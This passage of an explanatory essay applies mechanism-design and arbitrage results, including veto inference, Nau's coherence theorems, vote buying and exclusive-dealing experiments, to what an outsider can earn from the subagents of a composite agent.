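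Cramton and Palfrey study what people learn from a refusal. In their model, each participant votes for or against a proposed rule, and a single veto sends everyone back to the status quo. What people infer from the veto doesn't matter if the status quo is no trade, or if it is a fixed price, since a buyer then only needs to know whether its own value exceeds the price. But in a double auction, the buyer's best bid depends on what it believes about the owner. If the owner vetoes a proposal and the buyer concludes that c must be high, the buyer may bid more than it otherwise would. A veto can therefore be worth something to the owner even if the proposal itself was an improvement.

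Cramton and Palfrey define a credible veto set to decide which inferences from a veto are reasonable. If everyone believes that the veto came from exactly the types in this set, those types do at least as well by vetoing as by accepting, and all other types do at least as well by accepting. A rule is ratifiable if, for each participant, either no credible veto set exists or there is one whose members are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting.

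Their main example involves two competing firms, each with a private unit cost that is uniform between 0 and 1. The firms consider forming a joint monopoly in which the lower-cost firm would do all the producing. If a veto revealed nothing, every type would accept. Even the type with the least to gain, which has a cost of about 0.22, expects 0.0999 from the monopoly and 0.093 from competition. But a rival can draw conclusions from a veto. If it concludes that the refusing firm's cost is below 0.444, it expects that firm to produce a lot and cuts its own output. This makes competition more profitable for the firm that refused, and for some low-cost types it becomes better than the monopoly. The proposal then isn't ratifiable, even though every type would have gained from it. An outsider could fail to sell a real improvement for the same reason.

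What a veto reveals can also help a bad proposal pass. Suppose the two firms vote on a rule that sets a small minimum output for any firm that produces at all. The rule hurts high-cost firms that would rather produce less, and they would veto it if they could do so without revealing their costs. But a veto suggests that the vetoing firm has high costs, which encourages its rival to expand. Cramton and Palfrey show that the rule is ratifiable if the minimum is small enough.

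This second result shows a limit of the zero-profit proof, which assumed that no type would accept less than it expected from the undisturbed double auction. If a refusal made the auction go badly for whoever refused, a subagent might accept a replacement slightly worse than the undisturbed auction. An outsider might then earn something even from a pair that already used the second-best rule. But it could not earn more than 1/24 in equilibrium, because each subagent can still refuse every deal and keep what it has, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that their broker's mechanism is the most profitable under that condition.

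Two subagents may keep a rule that leaves an outsider something to earn, even when they are free to replace it. *Resilient Allocation Rules for Bilateral Trade* (Lagunoff, 1995) studies which rules remain in force when two traders can make any finite series of offers and counter-offers about the rule. Rules that are efficient at the interim stage, including the second-best rule, survive whichever trader speaks first. Some inefficient rules also survive.

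### The most that voluntary trades can yield

A simpler limit applies to any outsider, whatever it knows and however c and v are distributed. Consider the sum of the subagents' money and the item's value to whoever holds it. If every trade leaves both subagents at least as well off, this total can't fall. It can rise only if the item moves to the subagent that values it more or the outsider puts in money. The outsider's profit therefore can't exceed the increase in the item's value.

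When c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, the increase is 0.2. The outsider might take nearly all of it, but only once, because the buyer won't sell the item back at a price the original owner would pay. If the outsider's offers involve gambles, a subagent may occasionally lose and the outsider may sometimes earn more than 0.2, but the limit still holds on average.

An outsider can earn at most the gain that the subagents have not yet realised when the outsider arrives. After a failed auction, this is only the gain that the auction missed. Before the auction, it also includes gains that the subagents would have secured without the outsider.

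The table compares the average gain the subagents would miss without the outsider to the profit an outsider who doesn't know their types can expect. In the two middle rows, every type must do at least as well as it would under the existing rule without interference.

| What the subagents have without the outsider | Average missed gain | Outsider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No way to trade | 0.167 | 0.042 |
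| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Second-best rule | 0.026 | 0 |
| Double auction that has failed, followed by a surprise offer | 0.026 | 0.001 |

In every row, the outsider's profit is at most a quarter of the missed gain, partly because the outsider too has to leave the subagents their information rents.

If a new item with new values appeared every day, the outsider could earn a fee every day, each time from a gain that had not existed the day before. The broker could keep collecting its 1/24 as long as the subagents found no other way to trade. The profit from surprise offers would change first, because after a few of them the subagents would start to expect the next one and adjust their prices.

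## Check what the outsider knows and which contracts it can offer

An outsider who knows only the range of c and v earns about 0.001 on average from a failed auction. One who knows both values exactly can earn much more. If c is 0.5, v is 0.7 and the auction has failed, it can offer the owner 0.501, ask the buyer for 0.699 and keep 0.198. Both subagents end up slightly better off than without a sale.

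### An outsider who knows the types

This outsider can set its prices as close to c and v as it likes, so it can take almost all of the missed gain. The gain missed by second-best bargaining averages 5/192. If the subagents have no other way to trade, the missed gain averages 1/6, four times what a broker without inside knowledge can earn.

Knowing only one of the values is worth half as much as knowing both. If the outsider knows c but not v, it does best to buy at c and ask the buyer for a price halfway between c and the highest v still possible. The outsider then earns 1/12 on average if the subagents can't trade without it, and 5/384 after a failed auction, when v is at most 0.25 above c.

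The informed outsider profits even if the subagents expect its offers. Subagents bargain harder when they expect offers from an ignorant outsider, but an informed outsider leaves them almost nothing to gain by waiting, so they can keep playing the linear equilibrium. Their combined expected gain is then 9/64 and the outsider's is 5/192, which together equal the whole first-best gain of 1/6.

But this works only if the outsider's knowledge comes from somewhere other than the auction. Suppose the outsider works out c and v from the ask and the bid, as the subagents can, and the owner knows this. An owner with a value of 0.5 then does best to ask 0.75, as an owner with a value of 0.75 would. The owner never sells in the auction, but the outsider pays it 0.75 whenever v is above 0.75. The owner's expected gain is 0.0625, twice what it would get from its usual ask of 0.583. The buyer has a similar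 reason to bid less, so the ask and the bid stop revealing c and v.

The outsider must also be able to make its offers final. If the owner knows that the outsider is informed, it can infer from an offer of 0.501 that the buyer will pay more, and it may hold out for a share of the gain. A second informed outsider would also help the subagents, because competition between the two outsiders would raise the price the owner receives and lower the price the buyer pays.

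An informed outsider who arrives before the auction can sometimes take more than the missed gain. When c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, the owner expects to gain 0.031 from the auction and the buyer expects to gain 0.101. If they infer nothing from the outsider's offers, the owner will therefore sell for just over 0.531 and the buyer will pay just under 0.599. An outsider who made such offers whenever they were profitable would earn about 0.065 on average, two and a half times the missed gain, and would leave the subagents worse off by at least 0.038.

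Subagents who understood this strategy would refuse the offer. The outsider makes an offer to an owner with a value of 0.5 only if the buyer's value v is above 0.589. An owner who infers this from the offer expects to gain 0.076 from the auction, so it won't accept a price of 0.531, which would gain it only 0.031. The extra profit therefore requires subagents who don't know that the outsider is informed or don't infer anything from its offers.

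### When inefficiency is the same as arbitrage

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) proves a general result linking missed gains to outside profit. It considers an economy in which each agent holds some money and goods and has publicly declared which trades it would accept. An arbitrage opportunity is a set of these trades that takes money out of the economy without adding any goods to it or leaving anyone with negative holdings. The theorem assumes that an agent who would accept a trade would also accept any fraction of it. If an item is indivisible, a lottery for it can serve as the fraction.

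They prove that there is no arbitrage opportunity if and only if a single set of prices fits everyone's declared trades. Prices fit when no agent values a little more of any good above its price, and any agent that already holds some of the good values a little more of it at exactly that price. This is a standard description of a Pareto-optimal economy, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

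For the owner and the buyer, this means the price can't be higher than the lowest amount the owner has offered to accept, or lower than the highest amount the buyer has offered to pay. If they had declared their true values of 0.5 and 0.7, the price would have to be at most 0.5 and at least 0.7, which is impossible. An outsider could then buy at 0.5, sell at 0.7 and take 0.2 out of the economy.

In the auction, however, the owner declares only that it will sell for 0.583, and the buyer declares only that it will pay 0.55. Any price between the two is consistent with both declarations, so there is no arbitrage opportunity. The same declarations could have come from an honest owner with a value of 0.583 and an honest buyer with a value of 0.55, who would have nothing to gain from trading.

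Nau and McCardle describe an economy without arbitrage as Pareto optimal only "insofar as can be determined from the revealed preferences". In *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, Nau (2011) states that an inefficient allocation offers a riskless profit if its existence is public knowledge and transaction costs are low.

So hidden types can keep an outsider from turning inefficiency into arbitrage. Nau and McCardle expect a few arbitrageurs to be enough to push an economy to an efficient state, but arbitrageurs can act only on gains they can find. The subagents also have a good reason to hide these gains, since an owner who publicly offers to sell for 0.5 may get no more than that.

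Nau (2011) acknowledges that people may keep their values secret for strategic reasons. He argues that explaining how much they reveal would lead to another game whose rules also need explaining, so the theory has to take the amount revealed as given at some point. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem partly explains why the subagents keep some of the gains hidden.

### Bets on what the subagents do

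An outsider who cannot trade the item might still be able to bet with the subagents on how they will behave. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, show when such bets give the outsider a riskless profit.

If a player chooses move j when it could have chosen k, it apparently prefers the payoffs from j, given what it expects the others to do. It should therefore accept a small bet that pays it the difference between what j and k would earn against the others' actual moves. The bet is cancelled if the player doesn't choose j. The outsider may combine any number of these bets, with any of the players.

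An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if no combination of bets lets the outsider profit in that outcome without risking a loss in another. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium, a concept due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, is easiest to picture with a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of moves at random from a known distribution π and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every player i, every recommended move j and every alternative k,

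Σ π(j, s) [uᵢ(j, s) − uᵢ(k, s)] ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and the sum runs over all the combinations s of the other players' moves. If the players randomise independently, this becomes the more familiar Nash equilibrium.

The expression in square brackets is also the payoff of the bet, which explains half of the theorem. In a correlated equilibrium, every acceptable bet has an expected payoff of at least zero to the player, and so does any combination of these bets to the players together. So if the players lose money to the outsider in an outcome with positive probability, they must win money from the outsider in another. The other half follows from linear programming duality: if no correlated equilibrium gives an outcome positive probability, some combination of bets lets the outsider profit in that outcome without losing money in any other.

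Jointly coherent outcomes can be very inefficient. In a game that Nau uses, two people want to meet at one of two places. If they meet at the first person's favourite place, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and the payoffs are reversed at the other place. If they miss each other, both get nothing. Tossing a coin to choose the place is a correlated equilibrium that gives each an expected payoff of 1.5. In another equilibrium, each independently goes to their own favourite place with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times out of nine, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. Missing each other is therefore jointly coherent, even though both would prefer to meet at either place.

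### The prisoner's dilemma

*Coherent Cooperation* (Nau, 2006) applies these bets to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. A player who cooperates therefore acts as if it would accept a bet that loses it 1. The outsider makes this bet with each player, and the bet applies only if that player cooperates. The outsider wins 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and nothing if both defect. Mutual defection is the only jointly coherent outcome, although each player would get 3 more from mutual cooperation.

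The bets omit the 4 that each player gains when the other switches from defecting to cooperating. This gain is the same whatever the player itself does, so it cancels out when the bet subtracts one payoff from another. Nau illustrates the problem with a second game, the prisoner's non-dilemma, which produces exactly the same bets even though mutual defection is the best outcome for both players.

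| Moves | Payoffs in the dilemma | Payoffs in the non-dilemma | Outsider's winnings from the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |

An outsider that sees only which bets the players will accept can't tell the two games apart, so it can't know whether mutual defection wastes 6 or nothing.

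### Why the two theorems disagree

Under the theorem about economies, an outsider can profit from any publicly known inefficiency, but under the theorem about games, it can't profit from mutual defection. The results differ because the theorems allow the outsider different contracts. It can arrange a package of trades among several agents in the economy, but in the game it can only bet with the players on the moves they choose separately.

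Suppose the outsider could also sell the players a binding agreement. Each would pay it 2.9 and promise to cooperate, provided the other signed too. Each would end up with 1.1 instead of 1, and the outsider would keep 5.8. The players' preferences haven't changed, but the outsider can now profit from the gains that each player's cooperation brings to the other. As with the broker who helped Alice and Bob, its profit is a fee, because both players finish better off.

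Nau also considers the case where the players can make an agreement without an outsider. Each submits a move along with a yes or no to a proposed deal, such as 4 each. If both say yes, they get the deal, and otherwise they play the moves they submitted. It is then jointly coherent for both to say yes while submitting "defect" as a fallback. Nau proves more generally that a deal is jointly coherent if it gives every player at least as much as some correlated equilibrium of the original game.

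However, every outcome that was jointly coherent before the deal became available remains so. If both players say no and defect, neither can do better by saying yes alone. Each still misses a gain of 3, and an outsider who can only bet on their moves still can't profit from that loss. Even when a good agreement exists, the outsider has to be able to sell it to both players together.

In some games, an outsider needs only small bets to profit from an inefficiency. Nau's 2011 paper describes two risk-averse people who each choose a side of a coin. One wins $1 from the other if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't. In equilibrium each chooses at random, and both would rather not play. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to each of them after a loss as after a win, so each would pay up to two-thirds of a cent for a policy that pays one cent if they lose.

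An outsider can sell each player one policy, for a total of nearly 1.33 cents. Exactly one player loses, so the outsider pays out one cent and keeps about a third of a cent for certain. The players together have less money than they would have without the policies, but each is better off by their own standards because they value insurance. The outsider's sure profit is again a fee for a service, which the players could have provided to each other with a $1 side bet that cancelled the game.

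Nau generalises this point in *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*. If players are risk-averse and the side bets they publicly accept leave no opportunity for arbitrage, their equilibrium payoffs are Pareto efficient in expectation. The owner and the buyer in the standard example are risk-neutral, so an outsider can't profit from them by selling insurance of this kind.

### Bets when the types are hidden

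The theorem about games assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) extends it to players with private types. Ruling out arbitrage then leads to a correlated version of Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type of player does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others' types. If the players can also send messages to a mediator, it leads to communication equilibrium, in which the mediator collects reports of the players' types before making recommendations, much like the coordinator in the honest version of the double auction.

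Game theorists usually assume that the players share a common prior, meaning they started with the same beliefs about how likely each type was. In Nau's approach, a common prior follows from the absence of arbitrage. If two players' betting odds on the types differed, an outsider could make a sure profit by taking opposite sides of a bet with them. The standard example already has a common prior.

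Under Myerson's 5/6 plan, a seller who values an item at $0 and a buyer who values it at $20 sometimes fail to trade. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of that plan, so any bet that a player's choice shows they would accept has an expected payoff of at least zero for that player. An outsider who combines such bets can't win when the trade fails without risking a loss in some other case.

An outsider who knows both values and can trade the item itself doesn't need these bets. Once the trade has failed, the outsider can buy the item for $1, sell it for $19 and keep $18. The failure is jointly coherent, so it isn't a sign of irrationality, but this outsider can still profit from it.

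*Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) argues that theories of rational choice for individuals, games and markets all rest on the principle of avoiding certain loss to observers. The owner and the buyer can satisfy this principle even when they fail to trade and a better-informed outsider profits from that failure.

### An outsider who sees each subagent's habits

An outsider may still profit when it knows less about what the subagents do than the bets assumed. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) considers an outsider who knows the payoffs of a game and how often each player chooses each move, but not how often particular combinations of moves occur. It suggests that a regulator checking for collusion in procurement auctions might be in this position if it can see each firm's bids but not which bids the firms made together.

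The outsider offers to recommend different moves in return for fees, which may be negative. Each fee can depend only on the move the player originally planned. The players can pay one another to share the costs and benefits. For every combination of original moves, the total fee can't exceed the players' total gain from switching, with each player's gain calculated as if the others kept their original moves. Chambers and colleagues prove that the observed frequencies fit some correlated equilibrium exactly when no such scheme has a positive expected profit.

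In their example of miscoordination, the first player chooses between T and B, and the second chooses among L, M and R. Both get 9 from T and L, 1 from B and M, and 0 from any other combination. The outsider sees that the first player chooses T and B equally often, while the second chooses L a quarter of the time and M three-quarters.

The second player is choosing M too often. M benefits the second player only when the first player chooses B, which happens half the time, so the second player must be choosing M while the first chooses T at least a quarter of the time. The outsider advises the second player to switch from M to L. This raises the second player's payoff by 9 if the first player chooses T and lowers it by 1 if the first player chooses B.

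The outsider charges the second player 9 whenever it was going to choose M, and pays the first player 10 whenever it chooses B. If the original moves were T and M, the outsider collects 9, which equals the gain from switching. If they were B and M, it pays out 1 overall, which covers the loss. If they were B and L, it pays out 10 and gets nothing back. Its expected profit is

9 × 3/4 − 10 × 1/2 = 7/4.

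This gain is only an average, because the outsider loses money whenever the first player chooses B. But the average doesn't depend on how the two players' moves are correlated, so the outsider doesn't need to know which combinations occur.

The outsider could earn more if it knew that the players choose independently and could set its fee by the combination they choose. It could then charge 9 for T and M, pay out 1 for B and M, and do nothing in the other cases. These two combinations each occur with probability 3/8, so the same recommendation would now earn 3 on average.

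Like the bets in the prisoner's dilemma, these schemes leave out the effect of one player's switch on the other player's payoff. When the second player switches from M to L, the first player's payoff changes from 0 to 9 if it chose T and from 1 to 0 if it chose B. If the players always chose B and M, they would get 1 each when they could have had 9 each, but neither could gain by switching alone. The outsider would have no profitable recommendation to sell unless it could offer a contract that moved both of them to T and L together.

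## Check whether the outsider can deal with subagents one at a time

An outsider who can make one subagent's payment depend on what another does can move both to an outcome they prefer. If the composite agent can act without every subagent's consent, the same kind of contract can also move the subagents to an outcome they all dislike.

### A majority that costs 0.3

Suppose three subagents decide by majority vote whether to accept an outsider's proposal, and each would lose 10 if it passed. Left alone, they would all vote no. But the outsider promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that decides the outcome and 0.1 for any other yes vote. The table shows what one subagent gets.

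| The other two votes | It votes no | It votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 |
| Both yes | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better for each subagent whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the outsider never has to pay the 11. It pays 0.3 in total, and the subagents lose 30.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates this scheme with three neighbours who own a green area that a developer wants to buy very cheaply. Dal Bó proves that the scheme works for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. A single neighbour who could decide alone would demand full compensation, so the committee is easier to corrupt than any of its members.

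This is a money pump because every subagent accepts its offer and the loss is certain. If the proposal transfers 10 from each subagent to the outsider, the outsider makes 29.7 and can make the same proposal again the next day. The three subagents all want the same thing, unlike the members of the majority that paid to go from X to Z to Y and back, who had conflicting rankings.

Promising to vote no doesn't help the subagents, because each still does better by breaking its promise. The bribes make the vote a prisoner's dilemma, in which a unanimous yes vote is jointly coherent.

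The subagents must believe the outsider's promise. If exactly two of them voted yes, it would owe them 22, so it has to seem able and willing to pay 22 in order to pay only 0.3. Dal Bó suggests that a company dealing with one legislature after another might keep such promises to protect its reputation. He thinks cheap capture may help explain why some American interest groups receive benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend on politics, although we can't tell from that ratio alone how they obtained the benefits.

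### What raises the price

The scheme depends on paying more for decisive votes. If the outsider can only offer a fixed amount for a yes vote, it has to compensate two of the three subagents in full, which costs just over 20. The same is true if the votes are secret and it can pay only according to the result. Hiding individual votes from outsiders raises the price from 0.3 to about 20, but that doesn't cover the third subagent's loss. An outsider who would gain 25 from the proposal would still pay to get it passed, even though the subagents lose a total of 30 before bribes.

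Subagents may also dislike the act of voting yes, perhaps because someone they represent would punish them for it. If each of them loses 1 by voting yes, regardless of the result, the outsider has to pay about 3 in total. Dal Bó uses this to explain why legislatures often vote publicly while general elections use secret ballots. Legislators answer to constituents who can punish a bad vote, but ordinary voters represent only themselves.

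Subagents gain little protection from keeping their losses private. If the outsider knows only that no subagent would lose more than 50, it can promise 51 for a decisive vote and still expect to pay 0.3. Even without payments tied to decisive votes, it can exploit the subagents' doubt about whether their votes matter. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, by Louis-Sidois and Musolff, studies the cheapest bribes that guarantee success when each member's loss is private. If the members vote simultaneously, the buyer bribes at least 50% more of them than it needs. This makes each vote less likely to be decisive, so members accept smaller bribes. Their earlier paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), found that a committee is more expensive to capture when a demanding majority requirement is combined with diverse members, and cheaper to capture when it is larger or when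 voting is transparent or sequential.

### Paying one buyer to harm both

An outsider doesn't need the group to vote if a contract signed by one subagent can harm another. The economists Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described such a case in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined it in 2000. A monopoly seller faces a more efficient rival that must sell to both of the market's two buyers to cover its fixed costs. The monopolist pays buyers to promise to buy only from it. If even one buyer signs, the rival stays out and both buyers pay monopoly prices.

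Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) turned this into a game in *Naked exclusion in the lab*. If neither buyer signs, each gets 500 and the seller gets 50. If at least one signs, each buyer gets 165 plus any payment for signing, and the seller gets 500 minus what it pays.

Keeping the rival out is worth 450 to the seller and costs each buyer 335, so the seller can't afford to compensate both. But it can offer one buyer 336 and the other nothing. The first buyer signs because the payment brings its total to 501, more than the 500 it would have if the rival entered. The second is left with 165, though it agreed to nothing. Economists call this a divide-and-conquer offer.

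The seller can do even better by approaching the buyers in turn. The first buyer knows that if it refuses, the seller will offer the second buyer 336, and the second will sign. The first would then get only 165, so it does better to sign for 1. The buyers together lose 669 and the seller gains 449, a net loss of 220. Segal later studied the general problem of contracts that affect people who haven't signed them, in a 1999 paper on contracting with externalities and a 2003 paper on divide-and-conquer offers.

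Boone and colleagues had 198 students play the game for money over twenty rounds. The table gives the averages for four ways of making the offers.

| Seller's offers | Rival kept out | Seller's payments when it was | Seller's profit | Buyers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
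| In turn, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

In theory, a seller who approaches the buyers in turn should always succeed and never pay more than 1. In the experiment, first buyers rejected almost every offer of 35 or less, much as people in other bargaining experiments reject very small shares. This made exclusion expensive but didn't prevent it. When the first offer was public, the buyers ended up with 342 less on average than if neither had signed. Subagents that accepted any improvement would have lost more.

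When sellers made different offers to the two buyers at the same time, only 27% of the offer pairs were divide-and-conquer. Sellers earned an average of 119 from these pairs, compared with 183 from the others. They often did better by offering both buyers moderate amounts and relying on each buyer to doubt that the other would refuse.

Communication helps buyers against some offers but not others. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found that it made exclusion less likely when the seller had to treat both buyers alike. Among buyers who could communicate, however, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make different offers. The working-paper version reports that divide-and-conquer offers were more common when buyers could talk, and that secret offers weakened the seller. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), which reports a later experiment that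 included the rival, found that communication between the rival and the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on letting the rival in.

In *Naked Exclusion*, a reply to Segal and Whinston, the original theorists Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) argue that the contracts normally cost too much and that this kind of exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. One is that firms need a minimum scale to operate. With the experiment's numbers, if the rival could survive on one customer, the seller would have to sign up each buyer separately, and would gain 225 from each signature but have to pay at least 335 for it.

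### When the subagents can agree to resist

In both the vote and the exclusive contracts, subagents suffer losses from choices they couldn't stop. The consent argument doesn't cover these cases because it applies only if every subagent affected by a change can veto it. The subagents also have no binding agreement that would penalize giving in.

Suppose the three voters had signed a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays 5 to each of the others. A yes vote then costs the voter 10 in fines, however the others vote. To get all three votes, the outsider must pay each voter 10, or 30 in total. The fines cancel out when everyone votes yes, so the outsider's payments exactly cover the voters' losses from the proposal. Getting only two votes would cost 40, because the outsider would have to compensate each of the two for both the fines and the proposal. The outsider will therefore go ahead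 only if it gains more than the voters lose.

The subagents can even profit from this contract. If they know that the outsider would gain 45, they can raise the fines to 7.5 for each of the others. The price then becomes 45, and each subagent ends up with a net gain of 5. Dal Bó notes that such contracts require members who can afford the fines and someone to enforce them, and he suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose.

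A committee that can't enforce fines could let its members switch to a unanimity rule. In Dal Bó's version, they vote secretly on the switch after hearing the bribe offers, which prevents almost-free capture. If the switch needs all three votes, the outsider can block it by paying one subagent about 10. If it needs two votes, blocking it and passing the proposal costs about 20. If any one subagent can demand unanimity, the cost is about 30.

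Private information doesn't prevent these defences if every type would lose from the proposal. A subagent that would lose 1 and another that would lose 50 both have reason to want a veto, and neither needs to reveal its loss to get one. Private information causes difficulty when some subagents might gain from the outsider's offer.

Suppose one subagent can accept offers on the composite's behalf. The outsider makes an offer that is worth c to this subagent and would leave the other worse off by v. The second subagent could pay the first to refuse. This is the standard example, with a refusal in place of the item, so even under the best mechanism the two agree on a refusal only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, they fail to agree, so the first subagent accepts the offer and together they end up 0.2 worse off than before the offer.

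When the same two subagents failed to trade an item, they kept what they had. Here, if they fail to agree, the composite accepts the harmful offer and they lose something they already had. The average loss from such failures is 5/192, or about 0.026, if they use the second-best rule. If the outsider gives them no time to bargain, the average loss from harmful offers rises to 1/6. Private information can therefore contribute to a real loss, but only when the composite can accept an offer without the consent of a subagent harmed by the offer.

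### What unanimity costs

Suppose the composite now requires both subagents to approve an offer. The first subagent has to pay the second for its consent, and they accept only if c exceeds v by at least 1/4. No offer can leave either of them worse off, but they reject some offers that would have benefited them jointly. By symmetry, these missed gains average 5/192, the same as the losses without the veto.

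In larger groups that can't make side payments, vetoes can cause much larger losses. Suppose a proposal changes each of three subagents' payoffs by a privately known amount, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 2, and each subagent votes yes if it would gain.

| Rule | Chance that the proposal passes | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes whenever the total gain is positive | 83% | 1.625 |
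| Majority | 74% | 1.556 |
| Unanimity | 30% | 0.889 |

Majority voting captures nearly all the available gain, but 44% of the time it passes a proposal that leaves one subagent worse off. Unanimity protects every subagent but gives up 0.667 on average. With ten subagents, at least six would approve the proposal 79% of the time, but all ten would approve it less than 2% of the time.

Which rule is better depends on how often an outsider can bribe the group. If a bribed proposal leaves each of the three subagents worse off by 1, majority voting remains better on average only when there are more than 4.5 ordinary proposals for every bribed one. But an outsider who profits from bribed proposals will make as many as the group allows, so limiting how often outsiders can call a vote may matter as much as the voting rule. Dal Bó also thinks giving every member a veto would make most real committees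 ineffective, and expects the best rule to balance protection from capture against the loss of good proposals.

### Would a unified agent be safer?

When every subagent can refuse, merging them into a single agent can either raise or lower what an outsider earns. This holds even though a coherence argument would support merging, and bribes that set one subagent against another would no longer work.

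Suppose the outsider is a buyer who values a purchase at 1. The composite agent can supply two parts, whose costs are private, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a divided composite, each subagent supplies one part and knows only its own cost. A unified agent has the same costs but knows both. In each case, the buyer uses the mechanism that earns it the most.

| What the buyer needs | Seller | Chance of a sale | Buyer's expected profit | Seller's expected gain |
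|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Divided | 12.5% | 1/24 (0.042) | 0.042 |
| Both parts | Unified | 22% | 2/27 (0.074) | 0.049 |
| Either part | Divided | 75% | 5/12 (0.417) | 0.167 |
| Either part | Unified | 67% | 0.385 | 0.153 |

If the buyer needs both parts, it does best to offer the unified agent a single price p. For prices up to 1, the chance that the two costs add up to less than p is p²/2, so the buyer's expected profit is (1 − p)p²/2, which is highest when p is 2/3.

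With a divided seller, the buyer has to leave each subagent an information rent, as the broker did, so it buys only if the costs add up to 1/2 or less. When it buys, it pays each subagent 1/2 minus the other's cost. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.4, the unified agent sells for 0.667 but the divided one doesn't sell. If both costs are 0.2, both sell, but the divided seller gets a total of 0.6 and the unified agent gets 0.667. The buyer still earns less on average from the divided seller because it buys less often.

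Subagents behave here like two monopolists who each add a markup to their part of a product. Each has an incentive to exaggerate its own cost and ignores the gain its partner loses if the sale falls through. A unified agent would consider the gains and costs of both.

If either part will do, the two subagents compete. The buyer's best plan is an auction with a maximum price of 1/2, in which it buys from the subagent with the lower cost and pays the other's cost or 1/2, whichever is less. With probability 1/4, both costs are below 1/2, and the buyer pays 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. With probability 1/2, only one cost is below 1/2, and the buyer pays 1/2 and earns 1/2. The buyer's expected profit is therefore 5/12.

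A unified agent doesn't compete with itself. The chance that its cheaper part costs less than p is 1 − (1 − p)², so the buyer's expected profit from offering p is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)²), which is highest when p is about 0.423. Unification reduces the buyer's profit, but it also reduces the seller's expected gain from 0.167 to 0.153. With a divided seller, the buyer can set a higher maximum price because competition often brings the price down.

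In both comparisons, the arrangement that gives the buyer more also gives the seller more. A low profit for an outsider may therefore just mean that the composite agent is missing sales. Since every subagent can refuse to take part, none of them expects a loss under any of these arrangements.

*Information, Control, and Organizational Structure* (Baron and Besanko, 1992) compares three ways for a regulator to deal with two units that make different components at costs only they know. The regulator can contract with one merged unit, with each unit separately, or with one unit that then subcontracts with the other. It strictly prefers the merged unit when the best output under separate contracts depends on the sum of the two costs. This matches the case in which the buyer needs both parts. Subcontracting is equivalent to separate contracts if the regulator can observe the contract between the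 units.

In a related 1995 result, the economists Richard Gilbert and Michael Riordan found that a regulator dealing with separate suppliers of complementary parts can lose more in information rents than it gains from competition, unless separation makes at least one stage substantially more competitive.

Subagents also have options between merging and staying apart. *Informational Alliances* (Baron and Besanko, 1999) studies suppliers who form an alliance before dealing with a buyer, based on private information they can verify among themselves. Such an alliance can be better for everyone, including the buyer, than a merger, separate contracts or subcontracting. A composite agent might likewise gain from letting its subagents prove some facts to one another while remaining separate.

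### Collusion between subagents who hide their costs

Subagents that remain separate might still try to act as one against the buyer, but they would have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. Suppose the buyer offers 2/3 for both parts and the subagents' costs are 0.2 and 0.4. A sale would gain the pair 0.067, and each subagent has a reason to exaggerate its cost to get a larger share. The private information that made their bargaining over an item inefficient can therefore also keep them from colluding well.

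Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analyse agents who can communicate and collude while still hiding information from one another. Che and Kim (2006) prove in *Robustly Collusion‐Proof Implementation* that, in a large class of cases with risk-neutral agents, the outsider can get as much as it would without collusion.

The buyer who needs both parts can do this by making its profit independent of what the subagents report. Suppose it pays the pair a total of 23/24 if it buys and charges them 1/24 in total if it doesn't. Their reports determine whether it buys and how they share the total. A suitable sharing rule leaves every type expecting as much as before and keeps honest reporting an equilibrium. The buyer then earns 1/24 either way. If the subagents secretly coordinate their reports, they may change what each gets, but not what the buyer earns.

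This works only if each subagent accepts the contract before they can collude. If they could honestly compare costs first, they would refuse together whenever their combined cost exceeded 23/24. But they would then effectively be a unified agent, and the buyer could earn 2/27 by offering 2/3. When the buyer needs only one of the two parts, comparing costs honestly would instead reduce the buyer's profit from 0.417 to 0.385.

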